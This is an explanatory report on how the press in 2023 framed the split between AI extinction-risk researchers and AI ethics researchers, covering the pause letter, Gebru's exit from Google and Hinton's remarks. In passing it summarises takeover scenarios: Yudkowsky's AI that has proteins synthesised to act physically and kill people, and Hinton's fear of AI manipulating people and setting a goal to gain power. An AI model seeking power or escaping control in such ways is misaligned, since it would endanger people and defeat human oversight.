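# How the press framed AI doomers and AI ethicists in 2023

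## The two groups and the events of 2023

In 2023, newspapers, magazines and broadcasters reported on two groups of researchers who warned about different dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). One group feared that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity. The other studied harms that AI was already causing, such as racial bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. Journalists and internet users often called the first group "doomers" and the second "ethicists", and much of the coverage presented them as opponents.

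Both "doomer" and "ethicist" are loaded terms. Calling a researcher a "doomer" suggests to readers how seriously to take the warning before they have seen any argument, and outlets used the word for people with quite different views. "Ethicist" sounds kinder, but it suggests that only one side cares about right and wrong. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) criticizes nearly all of the usual vocabulary. It notes that people who worry about extinction are also making a moral argument, often about the interests of future generations. It also objects that "safety", if it means only preventing extinction, leaves out people singled out by a biased police system, and that "near-term" and "long-term" are misleading because bias will not go away soon and loss of control could do serious harm within a decade.

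Two plainer names avoid some of this. The *extinction-risk side* means people whose main warning in 2023 was that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The *ethics side* means researchers whose main warning was about harms AI was already causing. This report keeps the word "ethics" because the field's conferences and research teams use it. Both names refer to what a person mainly warned about and don't imply membership in a group.

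### What each side warned of

The extinction-risk side argues that companies are trying to build systems that outthink people, but nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues aims people would accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on this danger for some two decades, gave a concrete example in TIME magazine in March 2023. Some laboratories make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them. An AI confined to the internet could send in its own sequences, use the proteins to build artificial life forms, and so begin to act in the physical world. It could kill people without hating them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

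The ethicists drew their evidence from systems already in use. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, became known partly for a 2018 study of software that analyses faces. The software made errors on dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time and was nearly perfect on white men, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. If police or employers rely on such software, its mistakes mostly affect people who already face discrimination.

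Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to a difference over probability. The extinction-risk side generally expects that someone will eventually build AI agents nobody can control, while the ethics side thinks this is very unlikely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. This difference leads to others, including over how to spend money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Work on extinction risk drew heavily on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, while work on present harms grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. Bristow and colleagues also find a fair amount of common ground, noting that neither side trusts technology companies to regulate themselves and that both support many of the same policies.

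Some researchers did both kinds of work. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented a paper at a leading AI ethics conference on how current AI might add to the risk of an existential catastrophe. How common this is depends on the measure. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same field, but of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they classed 51% as mixed. That test is loose because it counts keywords, and a single term from the other field can be enough to class an author as mixed. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea of two entirely separate groups.

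### Gebru's exit from Google

Several of the people reporters called in 2023 already had a public history. The best-known episode took place in late 2020 at Google, where Gebru co-led the Ethical AI team. In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to withdraw a paper on the pitfalls of large language models, the text-generating software that later powered ChatGPT, or to remove her name and those of several colleagues from it. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Gebru offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for the future; otherwise she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer, objected to parts of that email and ended Gebru's employment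 sooner than Gebru had proposed. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote to staff that she and her coauthors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, that the paper ignored relevant research, and that the company respected "her decision to resign". Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that she learned of her departure from people who worked for her. The accounts agree that she set conditions and spoke of leaving later if Google refused them, but differ on whether that amounts to a resignation.

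The paper came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru's co-authors were the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had taken confidential documents.

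### March to May 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model in mid-March 2023. The events that the press then reported as a dispute over AI's dangers took place within about nine weeks.

**The pause letter, 28–29 March.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's page dates the letter 22 March, but it became public about a week later. The physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the institute, as Fortune (2023) reported at the time. Signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The list grew from just over a thousand names to more than 30,000. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future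 of Life Institute, 2023) asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The same paragraph asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and further down the letter called for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. It cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support.

On 29 March, *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current conditions, is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and wrote that states enforcing it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

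On 31 March, the four Stochastic Parrots authors replied to the letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, that they had themselves proposed in 2021. But in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion towards imagined machines. This was an early statement of what became known as the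 distraction hypothesis. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Bender was a professor in Seattle, and Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face. TechCrunch's reporter, in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, mistakenly wrote that Google had pushed out all four and that they now worked together at DAIR.

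Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had done much of the research on neural networks that underlies modern AI. He gave Google notice in April, and the New York Times broke the news on 1 May. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), Hinton said that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and that part of him regretted his life's work. He tweeted the same day that he had not left in order to criticise Google, as CNN reported. Metz described Hinton's path as one from "AI groundbreaker to doomsayer", but Hinton's position was milder than that word suggests. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said he expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term and did not think that development should stop. His nightmare case was a bad actor who lets robots choose their own intermediate goals, one of which might be "I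 need to get more power".

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals among the signatories. The statement did not mention present harms, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the damage AI was already doing.

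### Frames, agendas and conflict

That choice is an example of *framing*, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of an event so that a particular reading seems natural. Suppose two researchers testify before a parliamentary committee on the same morning. An engineer says that a future AI system might slip out of human control. A sociologist says that software for screening job applicants already turns away qualified people, and adds that the engineer's fear is speculative. Both ask for a law requiring companies to submit new systems to outside testing.

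One newspaper opens its report: "AI experts clashed in parliament yesterday over whether the technology could destroy humanity." Another opens: "Two AI researchers who agree on little else urged parliament yesterday to make companies submit to outside tests." Neither reporter has made anything up, and both may give the same facts, but the first has used a *conflict frame*, which tells a story as a fight between opposing people or camps. Readers of the first report will probably remember two sides and wonder which is right, while readers of the second will probably remember a proposed law.

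*Agenda-setting* is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, and it can happen however those issues are framed. Suppose every newspaper covers the hearing and none covers a court case that day about faulty software in a benefits office. Readers may come to think the hearing's subject is more important simply because they keep seeing it. According to *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a comparison of AI news across world regions, news organisations direct public attention by choosing which events count as news and then framing them. The events they choose tend to be sudden. Research reviewed in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish coverage, found that news about generative AI spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. This gives an advantage to anyone who can create an event. A campaign group can choose the day it releases an open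 letter, but there is no obvious day to report on a hiring tool that has been rejecting the wrong people for years.

The conflict frame left things out, but it had some basis, since the reply of 31 March was a real and deliberate attack on the pause letter. It is harder to establish how typical such attacks were. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how 3,555 research papers from the two fields dealt with the other field. It classified only 32 papers as confrontational and placed 95.4% in a category it calls disengagement. That category includes papers that never mention the other field, so much of it may be ordinary work on a different subject rather than a snub. Researchers also tend to quarrel on social media, in open letters and in interviews, which a count of papers misses. Still, the results suggest that a reader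 who knew the two fields only through the events of 2023 would overestimate how much time they spent fighting each other.

Different people in the press made these choices. A reporter decides whom to call, which quotations to keep and what goes into the first paragraph. At many outlets an editor writes the headline, often under pressure to fit a small space and attract clicks, and the reporter may not see it before publication. Opinion editors choose which outsiders to publish. *Time* let Yudkowsky make his case in his own words, which is a different decision from assigning a reporter to write about him. Other outlets then reprint some articles. The *San Juan Daily Star* reprinted Metz's article on Hinton, so the word "doomsayer" reached readers in Puerto Rico who may not have read the *New York Times*.

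## How reporters sorted researchers into camps

In 2022 and 2023, several outlets published guides to the factions in the debate about AI. The writers typically divided the people arguing into a few groups, named each group, summarised its beliefs and listed some of its members. The guides gave newcomers a quick, rough idea of who was who, but the writers disagreed about how many groups there were, what made someone a member, and where to put some of the best-known people in the field.

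### Two factions in 2022

The press was sorting researchers into camps before the pause letter. In August 2022, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vox published Kelsey Piper's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), which sorted researchers by the problem they worked on. People in AI ethics studied privacy and bias, such as software denying a woman the credit limit it would give an equally qualified man. People in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their makers want, worried that current ways of training and overseeing AI would stop working as systems became more powerful.

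Piper called these "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other" and described each side's complaint, in a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project (2022) reprinted. Ethics researchers accused the alignment camp of ignoring real problems in favour of ones that might never arise. In support, Piper cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who admitted that some people working on long-term policy tended to ignore or minimise immediate harms. Many alignment researchers thought that much of the ethics work at leading AI companies was public relations, which let firms look concerned without changing what they built.

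The complaint about public relations applies to ethics teams inside companies, not to independent critics, and Gebru had left Google in a dispute over how much freedom such a team had. So even in this early version, part of the alignment side's scorn was for the companies, and the two camps were not quite accusing each other.

Piper also noted that the groups often worked on similar problems, and she saw no need for the quarrel. Climate scientists who study today's heatwaves don't usually condemn colleagues who study the worst possible effects of future warming. The headline nevertheless described the factions as "deeply divided".

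### How many camps there were

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) came out on 31 March, the same day as the Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the pause letter. Despite the headline, it is mainly a list of dangers. Reed Albergotti and Louise Matsakis briefly described four groups: researchers who want to race ahead, others who want caution, others who focus on social issues, and others who want to stop AI indefinitely. They then broke the debate into five areas of criticism: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. These are not camps, because one person can hold all five worries. Albergotti (2023) described the list better than the headline's "factions" did when he told subscribers, in the newsletter that carried the article, that the dangers were too diverse to fit under a single call for a pause.

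The two reporters linked only one person, Yudkowsky, to any of the five worries. They put him under "killer robots" with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, although the scenario he had described in *Time* two days earlier involved no robots. The paragraph on bias names nobody, so readers would learn from it that biased software existed, but not that anyone had spent years studying it. A list of links at the end does mention two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, for their argument that the pause letter distracted from real issues.

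In an April 2023 guide, republished as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), the Washington Post sorted people into four camps: AI safety, AGI believers, AI doomers and AI ethicists. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as a human being. The Post gave each camp its own heading and described its argument, the people and money behind it, and how much influence it had. But the Post warned that the groups were "fairly fluid" and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions.

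David Meyer (2023) identified three extremes in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, published in Fortune in June. One was the belief that AI threatens civilisation. Meyer chose one person to represent each of the other two. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former AI researcher at Google, had just told a festival audience in Berlin that talk of superintelligence diverted attention from surveillance and bias. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had just published an essay arguing that AI would save the world and that everyone should build it as fast as they could.

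Meyer classed Whittaker as an extremist because of an answer she gave after the speech. Asked by Meyer whether today's AI had any good uses, she replied that these were hypotheticals which would require big changes to the industry's incentives. Meyer thus classified the ethics side by its attitude to AI's benefits, whereas Piper had classified it by the harms it studied. Meyer also regretted that three extremes would make it hard to find a "nuanced middle ground". A middle position makes sense on a question such as how strictly to regulate AI, but the answer to whether people could lose control of a future system may well lie at one extreme.

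In September the New York Times published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. It also divides the debate into three factions, but different ones: doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The reformers are roughly the ethics side. The warriors talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China, some out of real concern and others, Schneier and Sanders argue, for money. The two wrote as advocates and made clear that they agreed with the reformers.

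These counts differ mainly because the writers counted different things. Semafor's reporters listed dangers, the Post described communities, Meyer picked out attitudes, and Schneier and Sanders looked for motives. Readers of all four articles would have had trouble reconciling them. The Post had no camp for national security, for example, and Schneier and Sanders had none for people who simply wanted AI to move faster. They discussed one such person, the investor Reid Hoffman, with the warriors.

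### Belief, money and identity

In its guide, the Post distinguished people in AI safety, who try to prevent powerful AI from harming humans, from doomers, who have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI *will* wipe out human life. Most later coverage blurred this useful distinction. The Post cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI could end humanity. Someone who holds that view might support more research and outside testing, while someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky does, has reason to demand that everything stop.

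Schneier and Sanders described a vision of a godlike AI that kills or enslaves everyone, then wrote, "These are the A.I. safety people." Their description treats anyone who works on safety as a doomsayer, however unlikely they think such an outcome is. Schneier and Sanders also named Hinton and Bengio as members of this group and credited them with creating systems like ChatGPT. OpenAI built ChatGPT, partly on Hinton and Bengio's earlier research, but neither of them worked there.

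In their Times essay, Schneier and Sanders also suggested sorting speakers by vocabulary, with those who talk about "safety" in one faction, those who talk about "ethics" or "integrity" in another, and those who talk about "security" in a third. Word choice is a fair clue to a researcher's background but much less reliable for a company, which can use all of these words. Schneier and Sanders put Altman with the warriors even though he had signed a statement about extinction four months earlier.

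Reporters often mentioned money, but almost always in connection with the people who feared extinction. Matsakis wrote in Semafor that the most extreme arguments came from a small group, many of them effective altruists with rich backers. The Post reported that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had received $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel and about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The Post named no donors to the ethicists.

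The Post's own details also show that money is a poor way to separate the camps, since donations and friendships linked three of the four. The Post lists Thiel's gift under both the AGI believers and the doomers. It describes Musk as a signatory of the pause letter, the biggest donor to the institute that organised it, and the man who brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders. It places Altman among the believers, but also mentions him under the doomers for suggesting that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

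Writers mentioned demographics mostly when describing the ethics side. The Post quoted the researchers Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, who had written that scholars of colour, many of them Black women, often did the crucial work on the failures of these models. Schneier and Sanders admitted that they had no census, but wrote that many leading reformers were women, people of colour or LGBTQ people, often motivated by their own experience of being harmed by algorithms. They described the doomsayers by their wealth, their liking for cryptocurrency and Musk's reported opinions about who should have children.

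Demography is a weak guide to which camp a researcher belongs to. Bristow and colleagues point out that people in many demographic groups take the loss of control seriously. Identity can still matter to what someone studies, since a dark-skinned researcher whose face a camera fails to detect has a reason to study such failures that a white colleague lacks. But sorting researchers by demography also carries a judgement. In the Times essay, the reformers' identities are a source of insight, while the doomsayers' wealth is a reason for suspicion. Neither is evidence of whether a future AI system could escape control.

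The names reporters used also conveyed approval or disapproval. Most newspapers use "reformer" as a compliment, but never "doomsayer." The Post used the respectable term "ethicist," while its introduction described one "sect" as certain that AI could kill us all. Meyer called that side a "brigade" and gave the ethics side no name, referring only to Whittaker's "firmly negative stance."

### Where the guides put Altman and Hinton

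Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is a good test of these categories because writers had plenty of information about him and still disagreed about how to classify him. The table below includes the Post, the Times essay and Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a version of an August Rolling Stone article. The article profiles ethics researchers and describes the "AI Doomers" in passing.

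| Article | Altman | Hinton | What decided Altman's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post guide, April 2023 (ITPro Today) | AGI believer | Absent | He leads a company whose mission is to build AGI |
| Rolling Stone, August 2023 (Rolling Stone India) | One of the "AI Doomers" | One of the "AI Doomers" | He signed the extinction statement |
| New York Times essay, September 2023 (Schneier on Security) | Warrior | Doomsayer | He sought regulation that could protect large AI companies |

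Semafor and Fortune put neither man in a camp. The Post's guide omits Hinton because he had not yet left Google or spoken to the New York Times. Once he had, the writers agreed on a label for him. They used the same label for Yudkowsky, which obscured the fact that Hinton did not share Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt.

Placing Altman in any of the three camps is defensible. He wanted to build AGI, he signed the statement, and he asked for rules that would have been costly for smaller rivals. But each article treated one of these facts as if it explained what sort of person he was.

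Suppose a guide sorted people by whether they thought AI could wipe out humanity, whether they built or financed advanced AI, and whether they wanted governments to regulate it. These three yes-or-no questions allow eight sets of answers. In 2023 Altman's public answer to all three was yes. Yudkowsky would have answered yes to the first and third, Gebru only to the third, and Andreessen only to the second. If the guide had one camp for each of the last three people, Altman would disagree with every camp on at least one question. A fourth camp would fit Altman, but other people would still have different sets of answers.

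The choice of label could therefore change how readers understood the same fact. Altman's call for regulation looks like fear if he is called a doomer and like a business strategy if he is called a warrior, though both may have motivated him.

### Was there ever one field to divide?

In July 2023 Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, published a post called *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. She argued that AI ethics and AI safety could not have split because they had never been one field.

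The word matters because a reader who thinks one expert community has divided might reasonably expect each half to keep some of its authority, and might wait for the experts to settle their differences. If the groups have separate origins, each must earn its own authority, and Bender did not think the extinction-risk group had done so. Bristow and colleagues cite the post's charge that the group's ideas contain nothing of value, and its remark that AI is unlikely to harm members of the elite unless it harms everyone else first.

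Bender was right about the history, since the two sides had separate origins. Bristow and colleagues note that in many cases they had never really dealt with each other. The Post's guide was open to the same objection, though it didn't use the word "schism". It introduced all four camps as subcultures clashing inside Silicon Valley's "insular AI sector", although Gebru had left that sector and now ran an institute that criticised it. The objection also applies to "faction", used in several headlines, because the word normally means part of a larger body.

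But a reporter could accept everything Bender wrote about the past and still need a word for the present rivalry. By the spring of 2023, both groups were addressing the same legislators and reporters about the same technology, and Bender and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors had replied to the pause letter within days. The history of the two fields also cannot establish that one side's ideas are worthless, because that is a claim about AI.

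### The case against two sides

In 2024, Bristow and colleagues focused more on the effects of getting used to thinking in pairs than on where the groups came from. They borrowed the idea of *ideological sorting* from political science, where it means that opinions on separate questions come to line up, so that knowing someone's view on one lets you predict their views on the others. Sorted groups are easier to stereotype. They also contain fewer "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side has a point and whose own side might listen. Bristow and colleagues feared that newcomers who read about two camps would pick one and adopt all its opinions, making the description true.

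They argue that opinions at the time did not line up so neatly. People disagreed about whether AI would soon do most paid work, whether chatbots were a real step forward, whether it was dangerous to publish powerful models for anyone to use, and whether companies gained from talk of extinction. Answers to these questions may be correlated, but plenty of people hold combinations that fit neither camp. The two camps also leave out open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and most people outside rich countries.

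Bristow and colleagues object to the term "alignment", Piper's name for the field in 2022, as well as to "ethics" and "safety". They think "misalignment" is a euphemism when a biased program turns down someone's loan application, because the word makes an injustice sound like a technical fault. They also suggest that the press would keep returning to one side's story because predictions of extinction are dramatic and attract readers, and because people tend to assume that pessimists are clever.

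Bristow and colleagues also state that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, but they don't measure by how much. They rely on the binary themselves, spending several pages on the stereotypes of "Ethics" and "Alignment", under a note advising busy readers to skip to the debunking. Although they call the binary false, they then concede that the groups do differ in their estimates of the danger, their values, their academic cultures, and how much they think developers can do about the problems.

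### The case for a map

Someone defending the guides could answer that the groups existed before any reporter described them and that the public needed to be told. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI, which implies that there was already a gap. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that Aaronson also admitted having believed, only months before, that the two fields were more or less the same. Most newspaper readers were less likely than a leading computer scientist to know the difference, so they needed it explained too.

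Studies of publications also found a divide. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one field, and that authors from different fields are further apart in the co-author network, with more colleagues linking one to the other. They conclude that the divide is structural as well as rhetorical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words in titles and abstracts. They found that terms such as "injustice", "recourse" and "intersectional" appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, and terms to do with catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and the inner circuits of AI models in safety papers.

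Some of that contrast comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the papers. Their 1,770 ethics papers all came from two conferences on AI ethics, while their 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier survey and a list of safety laboratories and researchers. Two groups of papers chosen by source will use different words, and work that belongs to neither group is mostly missing. So the comparison shows how the two literatures differ, but it can't show that research on AI's dangers falls into exactly two groups.

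Even these two groups of papers overlapped a lot. The researchers identified seven kinds of risk that both fields studied, including systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse. They also found that the two literatures grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the ethics average. They warn that AI writing tools may account for some of this by making all abstracts sound similar. Still, neither "schism" nor "war" naturally describes two fields that started apart and have been moving closer together.

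The evidence therefore supports part of the defence, because two research communities did exist and a reporter who denied it in 2023 would have misled readers. But the evidence covers only people who write research papers, and nobody had shown that executives and investors fell into the same kind of clusters. The most obvious mistakes in the guides were their placements of executives and investors, such as Altman and Musk, whose positions depended as much on business as on ideas.

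Reporters could have given readers the map they needed without sorting researchers into camps. Bristow and colleagues reproduce several charts that place opinions along multiple scales at once, so two people can be close on one question and far apart on another. A newspaper could do something similar with a short table of names and questions, which would take up no more space than four headings and four lists of members. The table would be less fun to read than a description of sects, which may be partly why reporters preferred camps.

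Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two fields can deal with each other. In *radical confrontation*, people try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they avoid the tensions altogether. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they share conferences and committees but talk past each other. In *critical bridging*, they map their disagreements openly while working together on problems that matter to both. A guide to rival factions can easily describe confrontation but has little room for the other three. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think careless confrontation crowds out mixed or uncertain positions and confuses newcomers, the readers for whom the guides were written.

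### The ethicists lose their place

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, also described a third group, the accelerationists, who think the main danger is too much caution because regulation could delay or prevent the benefits of AI. He found people arguing for all three ways of setting two of these groups against the third.

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yann LeCun of Meta, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark that AI poses no existential threat. Häggström calls Mitchell an AI ethicist, although she is a computer scientist who studies complex systems, and she is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper. Häggström would group ethics with safety, since both want companies to be more careful. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism,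 arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements and ultimately want superintelligence. The first alliance looks natural if the question is extinction, the second if it is regulation, and the third if it is the kind of future people should want.

Häggström also sees the hostility between ethics and safety as lopsided. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Häggström is not a neutral judge, and Bristow and colleagues record that ethics researchers have had their concerns dismissed as "pet issues". The two accounts can both be right, because a group can dismiss another's concerns without asking it to be quiet.

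By the end of 2023 the press was turning to a different fight. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Two days after the dismissal, the Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), with a subheading about "doomers and boomers" fighting for dominance. The article acknowledged in its opening paragraph that the board's reasons were unclear. In December Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) described a hardening divide among venture capitalists and reported that Andreessen's firm would start donating to politicians who shared its views on technology.

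In March 2026, the replacement was complete in at least one prominent guide. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes a scale from accelerationists to doomers, with company leaders in between. This is an improvement on separate camps because it allows for intermediate positions. Anthropic is nearer the doomers, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lean towards the accelerationists. According to the article, Altman has "signaled sympathy" for accelerationism, which is the fourth position reporters have given him in three years.

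But Gebru doesn't fit anywhere on this scale. Accelerationists think that fears of extinction are overblown and that governments should keep out of the way. Much of the ethics side agreed about extinction but strongly rejected the idea that governments should keep out. When Vox published Piper's guide in 2022, ethicists were one of only two factions. Now Vox covered surveillance, long one of the ethics side's main subjects, through a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's AI for surveillance.

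Other coverage in 2026 focused on an even narrower group of people. Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious". In August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described technology leaders competing to persuade Washington either that safety comes from spreading powerful AI or that it comes from containing it. These few prominent examples can't show how common the new pairing was. The most likely explanation for it is that the companies had become the news. They had put money into elections and had government contracts at stake, and their leaders were attacking each other by name.

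Academics were writing about these divisions at the same time as the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of the divide between ethics and safety dates from the same month as Vox's article on accelerationists and doomers.

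## How quotation turned a disagreement into a personal dispute

Many readers learned of the disagreement more from researchers' remarks about one another than from guides to the camps. A reporter can produce a personal feud without inventing anything, by asking one researcher about another, printing the sharpest part of the answer, and then asking a third person to react to it. By then people are discussing the remark, and often no longer the question that prompted it.

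The best-documented case from 2023 is that of Hinton and Gebru, who, by Hinton's account, had never dealt with each other at Google.

### The question on CNN

People were already comparing the two when the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. Thalen's Daily Dot article, *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, collected reactions from Twitter. One user complained that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones over which Gebru and her team had lost their places at Google. Whittaker tweeted that she did not dispute that AI posed risks, but she was annoyed by "the pattern", in which women had raised the alarm years earlier and lost their jobs for it.

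On 2 May 2023 Jake Tapper briefly interviewed Hinton on television. According to the transcript from CNN (2023), Tapper began by asking how AI could kill people and what anyone could do about it. Hinton said that a much smarter system would be very good at manipulating people, and that he wasn't sure the problem had a solution. Tapper then said that whistleblowers had been warning about AI for years and that Google had forced out one of them, Gebru, for voicing "his concerns". He asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more.

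Hinton pointed out that Gebru is a woman, and Tapper apologised. Hinton then said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his own and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Tapper moved on to a clip of Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

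Tapper had asked about Hinton's behaviour, but Hinton mostly compared dangers and never said whether he had any regrets. His first sentence fairly corrected Tapper, who had spoken as if all the warnings were about the same thing, when the Stochastic Parrots paper was not about machines taking over. But because Tapper didn't repeat the question, the comparison sounded like Hinton's reason for not supporting a colleague.

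The word "existentially" caused further trouble. People who study extinction use "existential risk" for a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In that sense Hinton's remark is hardly controversial, because biased hiring software will not end humanity. Someone who doesn't know the jargon could easily think he meant that discrimination does not threaten anybody's existence, which is false, since people have gone to jail because of faulty face recognition.

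### What later articles kept

CNN's own written story, Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, focused on a different line. It opened with Hinton's decision that he "had to" blow the whistle, and the next paragraph quoted Hinton's on-air statement that he wanted to "sort of" do so. The stronger version invited an obvious objection, because Tapper had just used "whistleblowers" for people who had got into trouble with their employer.

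Fast Company put the remark about Gebru to Whittaker in an interview published the same month, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. The interviewer first asked what she made of Hinton's "big media tour", and she called it an "autumn-years redemption tour". The interviewer then asked whether she had known Hinton at Google and whether he had supported her when she organised staff against a military contract. She said she had not seen him at any of the rallies. The interviewer brought up CNN only after these questions, telling her that Hinton had "downplayed" Gebru's concerns by saying her ideas were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

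That summary changed both sides of Hinton's comparison. He had compared a danger with "their concerns", apparently meaning those of the whistleblowers in general. The summary turned his claim that one danger was worse than another into a claim that his thinking was more serious than Gebru's.

Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms were existential, when they fell hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took Hinton's remark to mean that he had millions of dollars and investments in many AI start-ups, so only a science-fiction machine that took power away from men like him could threaten his existence. Later the interviewer quoted Hinton's sentence about leaving first, and Whittaker replied that he was right "if personal ease is your metric". The interviewer never quoted the sentence in which Hinton said that his concerns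 were different. Fast Company had asked Hinton for comment and received no response.

Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, made a different change in an op-ed for West Hawaii Today (2023) on 25 May. He quoted all three sentences of Hinton's answer but wrote that the interviewer had asked about "Gebru's critique". That wording makes the answer read as a verdict on her research, but as a reply to Tapper's actual question, it looks more like an attempt to avoid an awkward subject.

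Hosseini thought Hinton either was undermining "the courageous act of an African woman" or knew of something far worse and would soon reveal it. Hosseini considered the first much more likely, and did not mention that Hinton had corrected Tapper about Gebru's sex. A simpler explanation is that Hinton thought extinction was worse than bias and said so. Hosseini also had a better argument that didn't depend on guessing at motives. Gebru and her co-authors had described specific faults and recommended specific remedies, such as documenting training data carefully, while Hinton had admitted that he had no solution.

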